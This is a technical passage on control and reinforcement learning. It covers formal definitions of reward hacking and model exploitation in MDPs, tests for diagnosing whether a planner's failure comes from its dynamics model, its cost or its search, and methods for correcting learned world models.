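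There will be an inversion unless the gradients point the same way throughout the open set. If they do, the two landscapes have the same contour lines there, and so the same ranking. In a finite MDP, a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so if the gradients point the same way throughout even one small region, the rankings agree everywhere.

The theorem gives no minimum size for an inversion, so it could involve two policies whose values differ by a millionth. Skalse and colleagues also warn that a hackable reward may never lead to hacking. Their definition counts policies with a low specified reward and a high true reward, such as, in their example, a robot solving climate change while learning to wash dishes, and optimisation is unlikely to find these.

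Laidlaw and colleagues consider the definition too restrictive to be useful and propose one based on a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. A specified reward counts as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward under the base policy. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces less true reward than the base policy does. Under this definition, hacking involves an actual loss of true reward, but whether it has occurred depends on the choice of base policy.

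### Where hacking and exploitation differ

A policy's value is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by the discounted number of visits. Changing one reward therefore changes the value in proportion. Changing one transition probability can alter how often the system visits every later state, so its effect on value is nonlinear. Probabilities also cannot be negative and must add up to 1, while rewards can take any value. Skalse and colleagues' proof relied on value being linear in the rewards, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed a different argument for models.

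Any case of exploitation can be recast as a case of hacking. Suppose π is better than π′ under the true dynamics but worse under the model. We can keep the true dynamics and define a new reward for each state-action pair, equal to the number of times π′ visits it minus the number of times π does. This reward ranks π′ above π, as the wrong model did. The construction reproduces one bad comparison, and does not show that changing the reward could make up for a wrong model.

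The reverse is not always possible. Suppose the intended reward in a cold room is 1 for every hour the heater is on, but the specified reward is 1 for every hour it is off. With γ = 0.9, "always off" is worth 10 under the specified reward and 0 under the intended one, while "always on" is worth 0 under the specified reward and 10 under the intended one. No error in the dynamics could cause this reversal, because the rewards depend only on the action and neither policy depends on the temperature. Bhamidipaty and colleagues' counterexample has this form.

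The two problems also differ when the controller chooses from a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic policies of a finite MDP. Skalse and colleagues prove that in this case a simplified reward always exists that makes some policies tie without reversing the ranking of any pair. They find it by gradually turning the true reward into its negative and stopping when two policies first tie. Bhamidipaty and colleagues add a minor condition that the original proof overlooked, and show that transition models have no such guarantee.

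Their example has three policies: one earns 1 at every step, one earns 0, and one falls in between. Every possible transition model ranks them in that order, so no model can give a different but harmless ranking. The missing guarantee is therefore less worrying than it seems, since no model error could mislead a planner choosing among these three. It is still an open question whether a simple condition determines when a different but harmless model exists for finite policy sets in general.

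### A safe planning horizon

To set aside trivial inversions, Bhamidipaty and colleagues introduce a tolerance, ε. An inversion counts only if the gap between the two policies is larger than ε in both calculations. The *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter to the total. If the reward is correct and lies between 0 and 1, and the model error is d, no inversion counts as long as the effective horizon is at most

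H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/d)] / 2

The formula comes from Lobel and Parr's bound. An inversion counts only if the model turns a true advantage of more than ε into a false disadvantage of more than ε. Its errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, so its error on at least one of them must exceed ε. H is the horizon at which the bound equals ε when there is no reward error.

For a tolerance of 1 and a model error of 0.01, H is (2 + √400)/2, or 11, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91. The largest possible value at that horizon is also 11, so the tolerance is about 9% of the full range. With the same tolerance, a horizon of 101 steps requires a model error of 0.0001, a hundred times smaller. At Dreamer's discount factor of 0.997, the effective horizon is 333 steps and the error would have to be below about 0.00001. A model learned from images is unlikely to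 be that accurate in every state, so such systems presumably depend on conditions much more favorable than the worst case.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared the limit with actual inversions in an MDP with three states and a discount factor of 0.9. They used one true model, four wrong ones, and a family of policies that choose the first of two actions with the same probability in every state. They found the last two models in the table by searching for exploitable ones.

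| Wrong model | Model error d | Largest actual inversion | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both actions have the same effect | 0.40 | 0 | 7.83 |
| Ranks the policies correctly | 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 |
| First exploitable model | 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |
| Second exploitable model | 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |

The limit was far above the actual figure for three of the four models and about twice the actual figure for the fourth. The model with the largest error produced a much smaller inversion than the one with an error of 0.64. The formula cannot be improved in general, because some pairs of models reach the limit exactly, but d is a poor guide to the harm in any particular case. The theory also assumes finitely many states and actions, so it covers temperatures and joint angles only if an engineer rounds them off.

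A small inversion does not guarantee a small loss either. The first model in the table gives every policy the same value, so it produces no inversion, but it also gives the planner no grounds for avoiding the worst policy. The tolerance can also exclude a misranking that causes a loss. Suppose that one policy is truly better than another by 1.8, but the model rates the better one lower by 0.1. With a tolerance of 1, this does not count as an inversion because the model's gap is too small, yet a planner choosing between the two would still pick the wrong policy and lose 1.8.

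## How can one tell which error caused a failure?

The bounds in the previous section assume the sizes of the errors are known. After a real failure, an engineer usually knows only the symptom, such as a room that is too warm or an arm that stopped in the wrong place. Four tests, ordered from least to most demanding, can narrow down the cause. They range from reading a log to replaying the same moment hundreds of times with different actions.

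### Prediction residuals

The simplest test needs only a log of the controller's predictions and measurements. If the dynamics model is accurate, the differences between them, called residuals, should be pure noise. Pelckmans (2015), in lecture notes on fitting models to measured systems, describes two checks. In 100 residuals, noise should change sign about 50 times, so fewer than 40 changes would be suspicious. The residuals should also be uncorrelated with the controller's inputs, because a correlation suggests that the model describes the inputs' effects incorrectly.

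The residuals for the heated room in case A, −1.5, −0.75 and −0.375 °C, fail both checks. All are negative, and each equals minus the number of units of heat delivered, so the model overestimates the warming from each unit by 1 °C.

Errors too small to notice in one time step can add up over many. Ng, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning*, fitted a dynamics model to 339 seconds of flying by a human pilot and tested it on another 140 seconds. The model worked in steps of a fiftieth of a second, but they also compared its predictions with the real flight over much longer intervals, checking that the helicopter's true state rarely strayed outside the model's error bars. The helicopter cost about $70,000, so they wanted to find the model's faults before the helicopter flew by itself.

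Feedback complicates the correlation check. Suppose a draught makes the room colder than predicted, and the controller responds with more heat. The residual then correlates with the heat that follows it, even if the model of the heater is perfect. MathWorks' software guide *What Is Residual Analysis* recommends focusing on correlations between residuals and earlier inputs when a system has feedback.

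Data from a settled controller are also of little use for telling errors apart. Once the leaky version of the room in case A has settled, every step has the same half unit of heat and the same residual of −1, so even a year of readings could not show whether the heater is weak, the room leaks, or both. To find out, the engineer has to disturb the room, for example by applying a full unit of heat. If that raises the temperature by 0.5 °C, the extra half unit added 0.5 °C, because half a unit only held the temperature steady. A full unit therefore adds 1 °C, and the leak removes 0.5 °C.

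A model can be wrong even when its residuals look clean. *Validity of the standard cross-correlation test for model structure validation* points out that the usual correlation test is valid only if the model is already rich enough to describe the real system, which is what the test is supposed to check, so considerable errors can go unnoticed. The log also covers only the actions the controller took. Suppose the house has a second heater, and the model wrongly predicts that switching it on will blow a fuse. The controller never uses that heater, so the error never shows up in the residuals.

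Bad residuals may not explain the failure. *Support Vector Machine Approach for Model-Plant Mismatch Detection* lists changed disturbances and poor tuning, along with model error, as reasons an industrial controller's performance gets worse. A failure can also occur without bad residuals, as when the room overheated in case B.

### Performance in the model and on the plant

Some prediction errors do not affect performance on the task. An engineer can ignore these by comparing the controller's score on the plant with its score in its own model, instead of comparing actual states with predicted ones.

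The computer scientist Andrew Ng and his colleagues report that an earlier controller for their helicopter flew in simulation but not in the air. In a Stanford lecture, Ng describes this comparison as the first step in diagnosing a failure. If the controller flies well in the simulator but badly outside it, the simulator is probably at fault. When a student asked what had been wrong with the helicopter, Ng replied that the problem changed all the time but was quite often the simulator.

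Some shortfall is normal even with a fairly good model, because a planner that compares many plans tends to choose one that the model overrates. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates this effect for N equally good plans whose predicted costs contain independent random errors with standard deviation σ. The chosen plan looks better than it is by about σ√(2 log N), or roughly 3σ for 300 plans. An engineer can measure the effect by also running some plans that the planner did not choose. If those perform as predicted and only the chosen ones fall short, the planner is selecting plans that the model overrates.

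Searching harder can widen the gap between predicted and executed results. In a simulated maze, *CriticJEPA* (2026) found that extra optimisation mainly improved the predicted score and did little for the executed result. *When More Planning Hurts* (2026) describes a scene in which a planner completed the task after 4 updates to its plan, with a predicted cost of 19.7. With 8 or 12 updates, it lowered the predicted cost to 10.3 but failed. The paper's possible explanations include inaccurate dynamics, a poor measure of distance, and later decisions by the controller.

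Comparing a predicted cost with a failed task can't separate those explanations because the two are different measurements. *PhyLatent* (2026) instead computes the same cost twice for a single decision. It restores the simulator to the moment of the decision, executes the plan, and applies the planner's cost to both the predicted and the real outcome. If the two costs differ, the prediction was wrong. If they agree and the task still failed, the cost or the search is worth examining, though the model may still have wrongly predicted the outcome of a plan that nobody executed, as with the second heater.

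### Scoring a better pilot

Ng's next test, the Optimization Verification test (*Machine Learning Yearning*, 2018), requires someone who does the task better than the controller. Ng applies it to a helicopter that has to land with its engine off. The controller's landings are bumpier and seem less safe than a human pilot's. The engineer scores a landing by each with the specified reward.

- If the pilot's landing scores higher, the reward ranks the two correctly, and the learning algorithm failed to find the better one.
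- If the pilot's landing scores the same or lower, the reward is at fault, because it does not put the better landing first.

For example, suppose the reward is 100 points, minus 10 for every metre from the landing mark and 20 for every metre per second of speed at touchdown. The pilot lands 2 metres from the mark at 0.5 metres per second, which scores 70. If the controller lands 3 metres away at 1.5 metres per second, it scores 40, and the search is at fault. If it lands exactly on the mark at 1 metre per second, it scores 80, and anyone who prefers the pilot's gentler landing has to change the reward. If the distance penalty stays the same, the two landings show only that the speed penalty must be more than 40 points per metre per second, since at 40 they tie.

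Ng's two verdicts don't cover errors in the dynamics model, which he checks for beforehand by comparing the simulator with real flight. That check can miss an error like the one about the second heater. To catch it, the engineer can also run the pilot's control inputs through the model and score the predicted landing. The scores below are again invented.

| Fault | Pilot, real | Controller, real | Pilot, predicted | Controller, predicted |
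|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner error | 70 | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| Model error | 70 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Wrong reward | 70 | 80 | 70 | 80 |

In the model-error row, the controller lands exactly as predicted, so comparing its simulated and real flights doesn't reveal the error. Ng's test would wrongly attribute the failure to the search, because the pilot scored higher. The model predicted that the pilot's approach would score only 30, so the controller would not have chosen it even with more searching. The replay works best over short stretches, since a simulated flight drifts away from the real one. Ng and colleagues reset their simulated helicopter to its true state every two seconds when they plotted its predictions against test data.

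The pilot only has to be better than the controller, but that can still be hard to arrange. The helicopter that Ng and colleagues trained hovered more steadily than a pilot whom the manufacturer had trained and licensed, so that pilot could not have served as the standard for hovering. A pilot may also score better because of better information. If the pilot can see a gust bending the grass and the controller has no wind sensor, the scores will indicate a search error, but a better search would not help. One landing is also too little evidence to decide what to repair. Ng recommends repeating the test over many failures and counting how many are attributed to each error, which shows how much each repair could help.

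Jia and colleagues apply the same idea to planners that use learned world models. Their reference is a *known solution*, a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, usually from a recorded demonstration. They score it with the planner's own cost, computed on the model's predictions. If it scores better than every plan the planner tried, the planner failed to find it, which they call a search failure. Otherwise, it is a scoring failure, which could come from the model or the planning cost.

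On PushT, a simulated task in which a small disc pushes a T-shaped block into position, a planner using the DINO-WM world model failed 34 of 96 test episodes. In 29 of those, the known solution scored better than everything the planner had tried. On Metaworld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, all 67 failures found with the same method were scoring failures.

Jia and colleagues also checked the test against failures whose cause they knew. They kept the PushT tasks and planner the same but stored the model's numbers less and less precisely, so any new failures had to come from the model. In 32 development tasks with DINO-WM, the share of failures with the scoring label rose from 22% at full precision to 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits. A second world model was more robust but also reached 100% at 3 bits.

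The labels also helped predict which repairs would work. With DINO-WM, a search four times as large raised successes on PushT from 62 to 70 out of 96, while on Metaworld they went from 45 to 43 out of 112. The second model's results fit this pattern less well, since its successes on Metaworld rose from 27 to 34, although a difference of that size could well be chance. A search label means only that the planner would have picked a working plan if it had come across one, so a larger search may still fail.

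### Swapping in the real outcomes

Ng, in *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides, describes a general way to find the weak part of a system with several components. Replace one component's output with the correct answer, and see how much the whole system improves. In a planner, this means replacing the predicted outcomes with real ones:

1. Save the state of the simulator when the planner makes a decision.
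2. Execute each of the planner's candidate plans from that state and record what happens.
3. Score every plan with the same planning cost, first on its predicted outcome and then on its real one.
4. Compare both rankings with how close each plan actually came to the goal.

If the planning cost gives a poor ranking on predictions but a good one on real outcomes, the error is in the model. If the ranking is poor on both, the planning cost is wrong, and the model may be wrong too.

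In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this test on LeWorldModel, a small world model that plans by distance between features. They executed the same 300 candidate plans from each of 64 starting states in each of four simulated tasks. The table gives the rank correlation between each plan's cost and its physical distance from the goal after 25 steps. A value of 1 means the cost ranks the plans correctly, and 0 means it does not help rank them.

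| Task | Cost on predicted outcomes | Cost on real outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher (move a jointed arm to a position) | 0.464 | 0.975 |
| PushT | 0.193 | 0.631 |
| TwoRoom (reach a point in two rooms joined by a door) | 0.060 | 0.300 |
| Cube (move a block with a robot arm) | 0.020 | 0.033 |

On Reacher, almost all the ranking errors came from the model. On PushT, replacing the model's predictions with real outcomes improved the ranking a great deal but left it imperfect, so both the model and the cost contributed errors. On Cube, using real outcomes made no useful difference. When Min and colleagues repeated the test with four other world models, real outcomes improved the ranking for all four on PushT and for none on Cube.

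The same swap identifies the cause of the scoring failures on Metaworld. Jia and colleagues compared pairs of plans for the same task, one successful and one failed. The cost function scored the successful plan better in 98% of pairs when applied to real outcomes, but in only 25%, worse than chance, when applied to predicted outcomes. The cost function was therefore sound, and the scoring failures came from errors in the model's predictions.

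Missing information can also look like wrong dynamics. Another world model in the study by Min and colleagues had a rank correlation on Reacher of 0.444 with predicted outcomes and 0.737 with real ones. When the researchers gave it more of the preceding images, the correlation for predicted outcomes rose to 0.718. A single image of an arm does not show how fast it is moving, so the model may well have lacked the information it needed to predict the arm's position.

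The test requires a system that can return to exactly the same state hundreds of times, which usually means a simulator. *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* warns that scoring the end of a plan can misdiagnose the model when the controller executes only the first part and then replans.

### Errors that change the choice

The size of a model's prediction error is a poor guide to whether it caused a failure. Suppose a room model predicts every temperature 2 °C too high, and three plans would actually bring the room to 18, 19 and 20 °C. The model predicts 20, 21 and 22 °C. If the target is 30 °C, the planner correctly chooses the last plan. If the target is 21 °C, it chooses the middle plan, although the last would actually come closest. An error that all the plans share acts like a shift in the target, so it matters when the plans end near the target and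 is mostly harmless when they end far from it.

Min and colleagues split the prediction error into a part that all candidate plans share and a part that differs between them. The shared part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. But in six of those 14, correcting only the part that differed led to better choices than correcting only the shared part, even though it left more total error.

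Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, divide the cost of a bad choice between the model and the planning cost. They execute 128 of the planner's final candidates and compare three of them: the plan the planner chose, the plan it would have chosen by applying the same cost to real outcomes, and the plan that truly came closest to the goal. The regret, here measured as a distance, then has two parts:

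regret = (error of chosen plan − error of real-outcome choice) + (error of real-outcome choice − error of best plan)

The first bracket is the selection part, which depends on the predictions. The second is the objective part, which would remain even with perfect predictions. Suppose the chosen plan leaves a cube 8 cm from its goal, the real-outcome choice leaves it 3 cm away, and the best plan leaves it 1 cm away. The regret is 7 cm, with 5 cm due to the model and 2 cm due to the cost. The selection part can also be negative, if a bad prediction combined with a bad cost happens to produce a better plan.

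Lu and colleagues count a bad choice as a prediction failure if using real outcomes instead of predicted ones would have led to a nearly optimal plan, and as an objective failure otherwise. In tests of two kinds of world model on five simulated tasks, prediction failures occurred in 28–94% of states and objective failures in 0–20%, depending on the model and task. The rule does not bias the count towards prediction failures, because a choice that involves both errors usually counts as an objective failure. But the test compares each choice only with other plans in the same pool. If a bad cost function has already led the whole search to the wrong area, the best plan in the pool may be nearly as bad as the chosen one, and the regret (the gap between the two) will be small.

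Lu and colleagues also show why training a model further may not improve the planner's choices. Training reduced prediction error by 23% both for DINO-WM on PushT and for LeWorldModel on Cube. On new test states, this narrowed the gap between the planner's choices and those based on real outcomes by 57% for PushT, but only 8% for Cube. To explain the difference, they rescale and shift the predicted costs to match the real-outcome costs as closely as possible, which doesn't change the order of the plans. They call the remaining error the *decision-relevant residual*. It fell by 19% on PushT and 3% on Cube. Some researchers train models for the decisions themselves.

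Lu and colleagues' own remedy leaves the training alone and combines three separately trained copies of the model. Each copy scores all the candidate plans, and the method rescales each copy's scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If sₘ(k) is copy m's rescaled cost for plan k, the planner chooses the plan with the lowest value of

mean of s₁(k), s₂(k), s₃(k) + standard deviation of s₁(k), s₂(k), s₃(k)

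Suppose the copies give plan A costs of −1.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and plan B costs of −0.6, −0.5 and −0.7. Planning with the first copy alone would select A. The rule selects B, which has a lower average cost and much less disagreement between copies.

This rule made better choices than a single copy in 12 of 18 combinations of model, task and training method. On PushT, it raised LeWorldModel's success rate from 89.6% to 92.0%, while a single copy that examined three times as many plans reached 89.3%. Across nine comparisons planned in advance, however, the success rate rose by an average of only half a percentage point. Averaging cancels mistakes that the copies make independently, but copies trained by the same method shared most of their mistakes. Averaging also doesn't change the planning objective.

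### Why the studies disagree

Singh's results seem to contradict all this. In the two-room world described earlier, replacing only the planning cost was enough to reach nearly all the goals 100 steps away. The planner looked 25 steps ahead, but the predictions were good enough for much longer plans. Even at 75 steps, the error in the predicted features was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing would move.

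Singh tried two replacements for the original feature distance. One computes the position from the features with a linear formula and measures the straight-line distance to the goal. The other is a *learned temporal-distance cost*, a small neural network trained on pairs of images from the same recording to predict how many steps separate them. For points equally far apart, this network predicts about 24% more steps if the wall lies between them, so it partly accounts for the detour through the door. The original feature distance is about 4% smaller when the wall lies between them. The table shows success on the distant goals for two trained versions of LeWorldModel, Singh's reproduction and the one its developers released.

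| Planning cost | Singh's version | Developers' version |
|---|---|---|
| Feature distance | 26% | 14% |
| Straight-line distance | 88% | 70% |
| Learned temporal distance | 98% | 34% |

On the developers' version, the learned cost does far worse than the linear one. That version predicts less accurately, and its predicted features drift from those of real images. A network trained only on real images made errors 74% larger on predicted scenes than on real ones, compared with 3% larger on Singh's version. Singh then trained it on predicted scenes too, which cut the increase to 11%, but the success rate still reached only 34%. Which cost worked best therefore depended on the quality of the model. When a system has both kinds of error, the gain from repairing one depends on how bad the other is.

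Much of the disagreement between the studies probably comes from the distance to the goal. Min and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both judge plans by their outcomes after 25 steps. When Singh placed the goals 25 steps away, planning with the original feature distance succeeded in 94% of trials, so a better cost could improve the results very little. The faults of the feature distance showed when the goals were 100 steps away and every plan ended far short of them.

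In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested this explanation on 16 Metaworld tasks by replacing the learned model with the real simulator, which predicts perfectly, and scoring plans by the true distance of the robot's hand and the objects from the target. The planner looked five steps ahead. It succeeded in 92% of trials when the target was also five steps ahead and in 41% when the target was twenty steps ahead. With the learned model, it succeeded in 40% of trials at twenty steps, so better predictions could hardly have helped there.

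A robot often has to move away from its goal before it can reach it, for instance to get its gripper into position. Scoring a short plan by its distance to the goal penalises that detour, so the resulting failure is a planning-cost error. Jia and colleagues saw the same problem on PushT, where doubling the distance to the goal turned half of DINO-WM's failures into scoring failures.

The tasks and the trained models also differ. On TwoRoom, where a wall makes straight-line distance misleading, Min and colleagues' results agree with Singh's. Even when computed on real outcomes, LeWorldModel's cost had a rank correlation of only 0.300 with true distance, while DINO-WM's reached 0.707. In *IMWM* (2026), the search caused the failures that remained after true dynamics replaced the learned predictions. The replacement barely helped, and on one task the planner did worse.

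The results on Cube are harder to reconcile. Min and colleagues found LeWorldModel's cost almost useless there even with real outcomes, whereas Lu and colleagues found more prediction failures than objective failures. One possible reason is that Min and colleagues grade how the cost ranks all 300 plans, while Lu and colleagues grade only the plan it ranks first. A cost can misorder most of the plans and still rank a good one first. The two studies also used different starting states and pools of plans, and neither isolates the cause of the disagreement.

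Singh's result is the most dramatic of the three but rests on the least evidence, with one toy environment, 50 trials per comparison, and one training run per model version. Across four versions, the success rate on distant goals with the original cost ranged from 14% to 80%, and it was higher when feature distance tracked true distance better. The versions differed in several training settings at once, so Singh could not tell which settings had made feature distance less accurate.

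### Judging the outcome

The "objective failures" in these studies are all planning-cost errors. Lu and colleagues could measure them because the benchmark defines success, for example as the distance between a cube and its goal. If the owner of a real robot also cared about scratches on the table, a plan that scratched it by dragging the cube straight to its goal would still be a complete success by this measure. Executing more plans and measuring the cube's position would not reveal the problem.

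Ng's test can detect objective misspecification because it starts from a judgement that the pilot flew better. Someone has to make that judgement without using the specified reward, or the test becomes circular. In case B of the heated room, suppose a visitor turns the heating down by hand until the room is at 21 °C. The specified objective, minus the number of degrees from 24 °C, gives the visitor's room −3 and the controller's room 0. The target is wrong if the people in the room say that they prefer 21 °C, and right if they say that they prefer 24 °C. The temperatures, heat and scores are the same in both cases, so they cannot show whether the target is wrong.

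The judges also need to see what matters to them. People comparing two rooms for five minutes will notice the temperature, but they may not notice the dry air until the next morning. Some methods instead try to infer what people want from their behavior, such as how often they open a window.

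## Which learning methods correct a wrong dynamics model?

Once an engineer has traced a failure to the dynamics model, they can correct the model with data from the plant. Every action the controller executes produces a labelled example, made up of the state before the action, the action, and the state after it, and nobody has to judge whether the outcome was good. In the heated room, a single burst of 1.5 units of heat was enough to show that the heater adds 1 °C per unit, not 2 °C. The methods differ mainly in where the examples come from and in what the controller does where it has no examples.

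### Fitting a model to a log

Control engineers call the estimation of a model from recorded inputs and outputs *system identification*. The standard approach is *maximum likelihood*, which picks the model parameters θ that make the recorded transitions as probable as possible. This is the same as minimising the loss

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, uₜ)

where p_θ is the probability that the model gives to the state that actually came next. For a linear model with Gaussian noise, the answer is ordinary least squares. If the room model has a single parameter b, the number of degrees that each unit of heat adds, the estimate is

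b = Σ uₜ(xₜ₊₁ − xₜ) / Σ uₜ²

If one unit raised the temperature by 1.1 °C and two units raised it by 1.9 °C, b is 4.9/5, or 0.98. *Comparative Study of Q-Learning for State-Feedback LQG Control with an Unknown Model* (2025) gives the matrix version for linear plants with many states and inputs, and shows that the estimate converges to the true parameters as the data accumulate.

That guarantee requires the true plant to be one of the candidate models. For example, the log for the room that leaks 0.5 °C per step might contain one step with half a unit of heat and no change in temperature, and another with a full unit and a rise of 0.5 °C. A model without a leak fits these data best with b = 0.4, although the true value is 1. As the first section showed, a controller that uses 0.4 overshoots further at every step. Refitting therefore turns a controller that settled 1 °C too low into one that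 never settles, and more data of the same kind would not help. A model that includes the leak would fit both steps exactly.

When the model's structure is roughly right, identification works well even on large industrial plants. In *An industrial case study on the combined identification and offset-free control*, Kuntz, Downs and colleagues (2023) fitted a new model for a chemical reactor whose controller had used the old one for decades. They collected data by changing the targets for three variables in eight pulses of about 30 minutes, while the existing controller kept enforcing its safety limits. The old model wrongly predicted that the temperature would reach two of the new targets. The first new model predicted the data well but showed spurious wiggles in its response to a sudden change, probably because it had fitted some of the noise. Penalizing large parameters removed the wiggles.

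The team then repeated the pulses on two days, one with each model. The average tracking cost, roughly the squared temperature error, was 38% lower with the new model. The trial was short, and although the cost function was the same on both days, the new controller also had a new state estimator derived from the model, so the better predictions may not account for the whole gain.

### Collecting data where the controller goes

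A planner searches for actions with low predicted cost and may find them in states that the logged data barely covers, where the model can badly underestimate the cost. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do.

Suppose that 1% of a log comes from one region and that the model's average error over the log is 0.01. The average error inside that region could be as high as 1. In that case, a policy that spends half its time there would have an average model error of 0.5, which is 50 times the average measured on the log.

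Ross and Bagnell write c(π) for the worst such ratio, over all states and actions, between how often policy π visits a state-action pair and how often the data include it. Let π̂ be the policy computed from a model that was fitted once, and let π′ be any other policy. Apart from planner error, the cost of π̂ exceeds that of π′ by at most

½[c(π̂) + c(π′)] · H · ε

ε is the model's average error on the data, and H is γC/(1 − γ)², where C is the range of the cost. The factor 1/(1 − γ)² also appeared in the simulation lemma. The difficult term is c(π̂), because the planner's choice of policy isn't known until the data have been collected.

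Their remedy is a loop:

1. Start with any model, and compute a good policy for it under the known cost function.
2. Collect transitions from the real system. Take about half from runs of the current policy, and the other half from an *exploration distribution*, such as states and actions from an expert's demonstrations.
3. Add these to all the earlier data and refit the model.
4. Compute a new policy for the new model, and go back to step 2.

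After enough rounds, the bound for the best policy in the sequence shrinks to c(π′) · H · ε, with ε now measured on the combined data. The term c(π̂) disappears because half the examples come from the planner's own policies. If the planner chooses a shortcut that the model predicts but that doesn't exist, the next round runs the machine there, and the resulting data correct the model.

The exploration half is also necessary. Engineers had long used a looser version of the loop by hand, and an earlier algorithm used an expert's demonstrations only in the first round. When Ross and Bagnell compared the methods on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables, the earlier algorithm improved at first and then stopped for lack of further demonstrations. Fitting the model once gave a good hovering policy with only one of three kinds of exploration data. The loop succeeded with all three and eventually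 hovered better than the expert controller, even when the controls took effect one step late, a delay the model had no variable to represent.

The guarantee is that either the loop finds a good policy or no model of the chosen kind has a low error on the combined data. In the second case, the engineer can conclude that the model lacks some necessary structure, such as the leak in the room.

A more practical objection is that the loop runs unproven policies on the real plant under the conditions where the model is least reliable. A helicopter can crash repeatedly without damage only in simulation. Kuntz and colleagues kept their experiment safe by staying close to normal operation, so their data contain little information about how the reactor behaves under other conditions.

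Researchers still use this kind of loop, as Jiang and colleagues did to refine their video model. Recent work also tries to make each new example more informative. Sending the machine wherever the prediction error is largest can fail because some errors never shrink, such as those from predicting static on a television. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) train a second network to estimate the error that will remain once the model has learned all it can, and reward exploration only for error above that estimate. If the model's error is 5 on the television and 2 on an unfamiliar door, and the estimates are 5 and 0, the reward is 0 for watching the television and 2 for exploring the door. In a small grid world, this method produced a more accurate model than rewarding either raw error or visits to unfamiliar states. The reward doesn't account for danger, so a real machine would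 need separate limits on where it may explore.

### Errors that grow along a plan

Even a model with small one-step errors can fail over a long plan, because the planner feeds each prediction back into the model as the next starting point. How fast the error grows depends on the plant. Suppose a model is exact except that it adds 0.1 too much at every step:

- If the plant halves any deviation from one step to the next, the prediction error levels off at 0.2.
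- If the plant preserves deviations, as the room that loses no heat does, the error reaches 2 after 20 steps.
- If the plant magnifies deviations by 20% a step, the error is about 18.7 after 20 steps.

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, found the same pattern in neural networks. In stable simulated systems, the error soon levelled off. It rose sharply as the systems approached instability, and in unstable ones it grew too fast to measure. The plant's dynamics affected long-range error more than the network's design did. A longer prediction horizon is therefore much riskier for an unstable system, such as a balancing robot, than for a stable one, such as a heated room.

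Part of the trouble comes from ordinary training, in which the model always starts from a recorded state. During planning, it starts from its own slightly wrong predictions, which it has never had to recover from. *Multi-step training* gives it that practice. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) adds together two losses, each with its own weight. If zₖ is the array of features computed from the k-th recorded image in a sequence of T, and aₖ is the action taken there, the losses are

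one-step loss = 1/(T − 1) · Σₖ ‖ẑₖ₊₁ − zₖ₊₁‖

rollout loss = Σⱼ ‖F(a₁, …, aⱼ; z₁) − zⱼ₊₁‖

In the first, the model predicts ẑₖ₊₁ from recorded features up to step k. In the second, F starts from the first image alone and runs on its own predictions for j steps, where j ranges from 2 to T − 1. The double bars denote the sum of absolute differences.

Training a model on its own predictions is an older idea than these models. Language researchers trained networks on their own generated histories in 2015, and Talvitie's hallucinated training, described earlier, also starts from imagined states. The approach has since spread to large visual models. *SkipWorld* (2026) trains a navigation model on chains of its own predictions, and *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to further train an existing robot video model on its own multi-step videos. *A Definition and Roadmap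 for World Models* (2026) still treats compounding error as an obstacle to long plans, even for models that predict each single step accurately.

The rollout loss in multi-step training compares predictions with what happened after the recorded actions, so it cannot show what other actions would have done. Another response is to predict fewer steps ahead. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* describes a 2019 method that kept errors small by branching off only short simulated runs. Lambert and colleagues point out that short runs give up much of the foresight that makes a model useful.

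### Ensembles and pessimism

A controller could avoid many bad plans if it had an estimate of where its model was unreliable. An *ensemble* of several copies of the model, trained from different random starting points and often on different samples of the data, can provide this estimate. The copies should agree where data are plentiful, but each extrapolates in its own way where data are scarce. Their disagreement therefore measures uncertainty caused by a lack of data, not noise in the plant. For example, after training on thousands of tosses of a fair coin, all the copies will predict heads with a probability of about 50%, so they agree even though each toss is unpredictable.

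PETS, a system from 2018, runs each candidate plan through an ensemble of dynamics models, so the predicted outcomes spread out where the models disagree. An ensemble can also guide data collection toward situations missing from the logged data, but it doesn't correct model errors on its own. Training and running several models also takes more computation than using one, which is one reason to use single-model methods like Curiosity-Critic.

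When no new data are available, the planner can instead avoid what the model does not know. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, describe two influential methods of this kind from 2020. MOPO lowers the predicted reward wherever the model is uncertain:

R̃(x, u) = R(x, u) − λU(x, u)

U(x, u) is the estimated uncertainty about the transition, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MOReL ends any simulated run whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, which confines plans to states that the data cover well.

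Suppose plan A has a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 4, while plan B has a predicted reward of 8 and an uncertainty of 0.5. With a penalty weight of λ = 1, the penalised scores are 6 and 7.5, so the planner picks B. With λ = 0.5, they are 8 and 7.75, so it picks A. The log cannot show which plan is better, because it contains little data on the states that A would reach. If A is the better plan, a strong penalty permanently excludes it, because the controller never collects the data that would reduce its uncertainty.

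Both methods also depend on an accurate uncertainty estimate. If every copy of the model makes the same mistake, their disagreement is zero, and so is the penalty. Lu and colleagues' copies shared most of their errors. Similarly, the room models in an ensemble could all predict the same wrong temperature if they all omit a leak.

### Robust control and disturbance estimates

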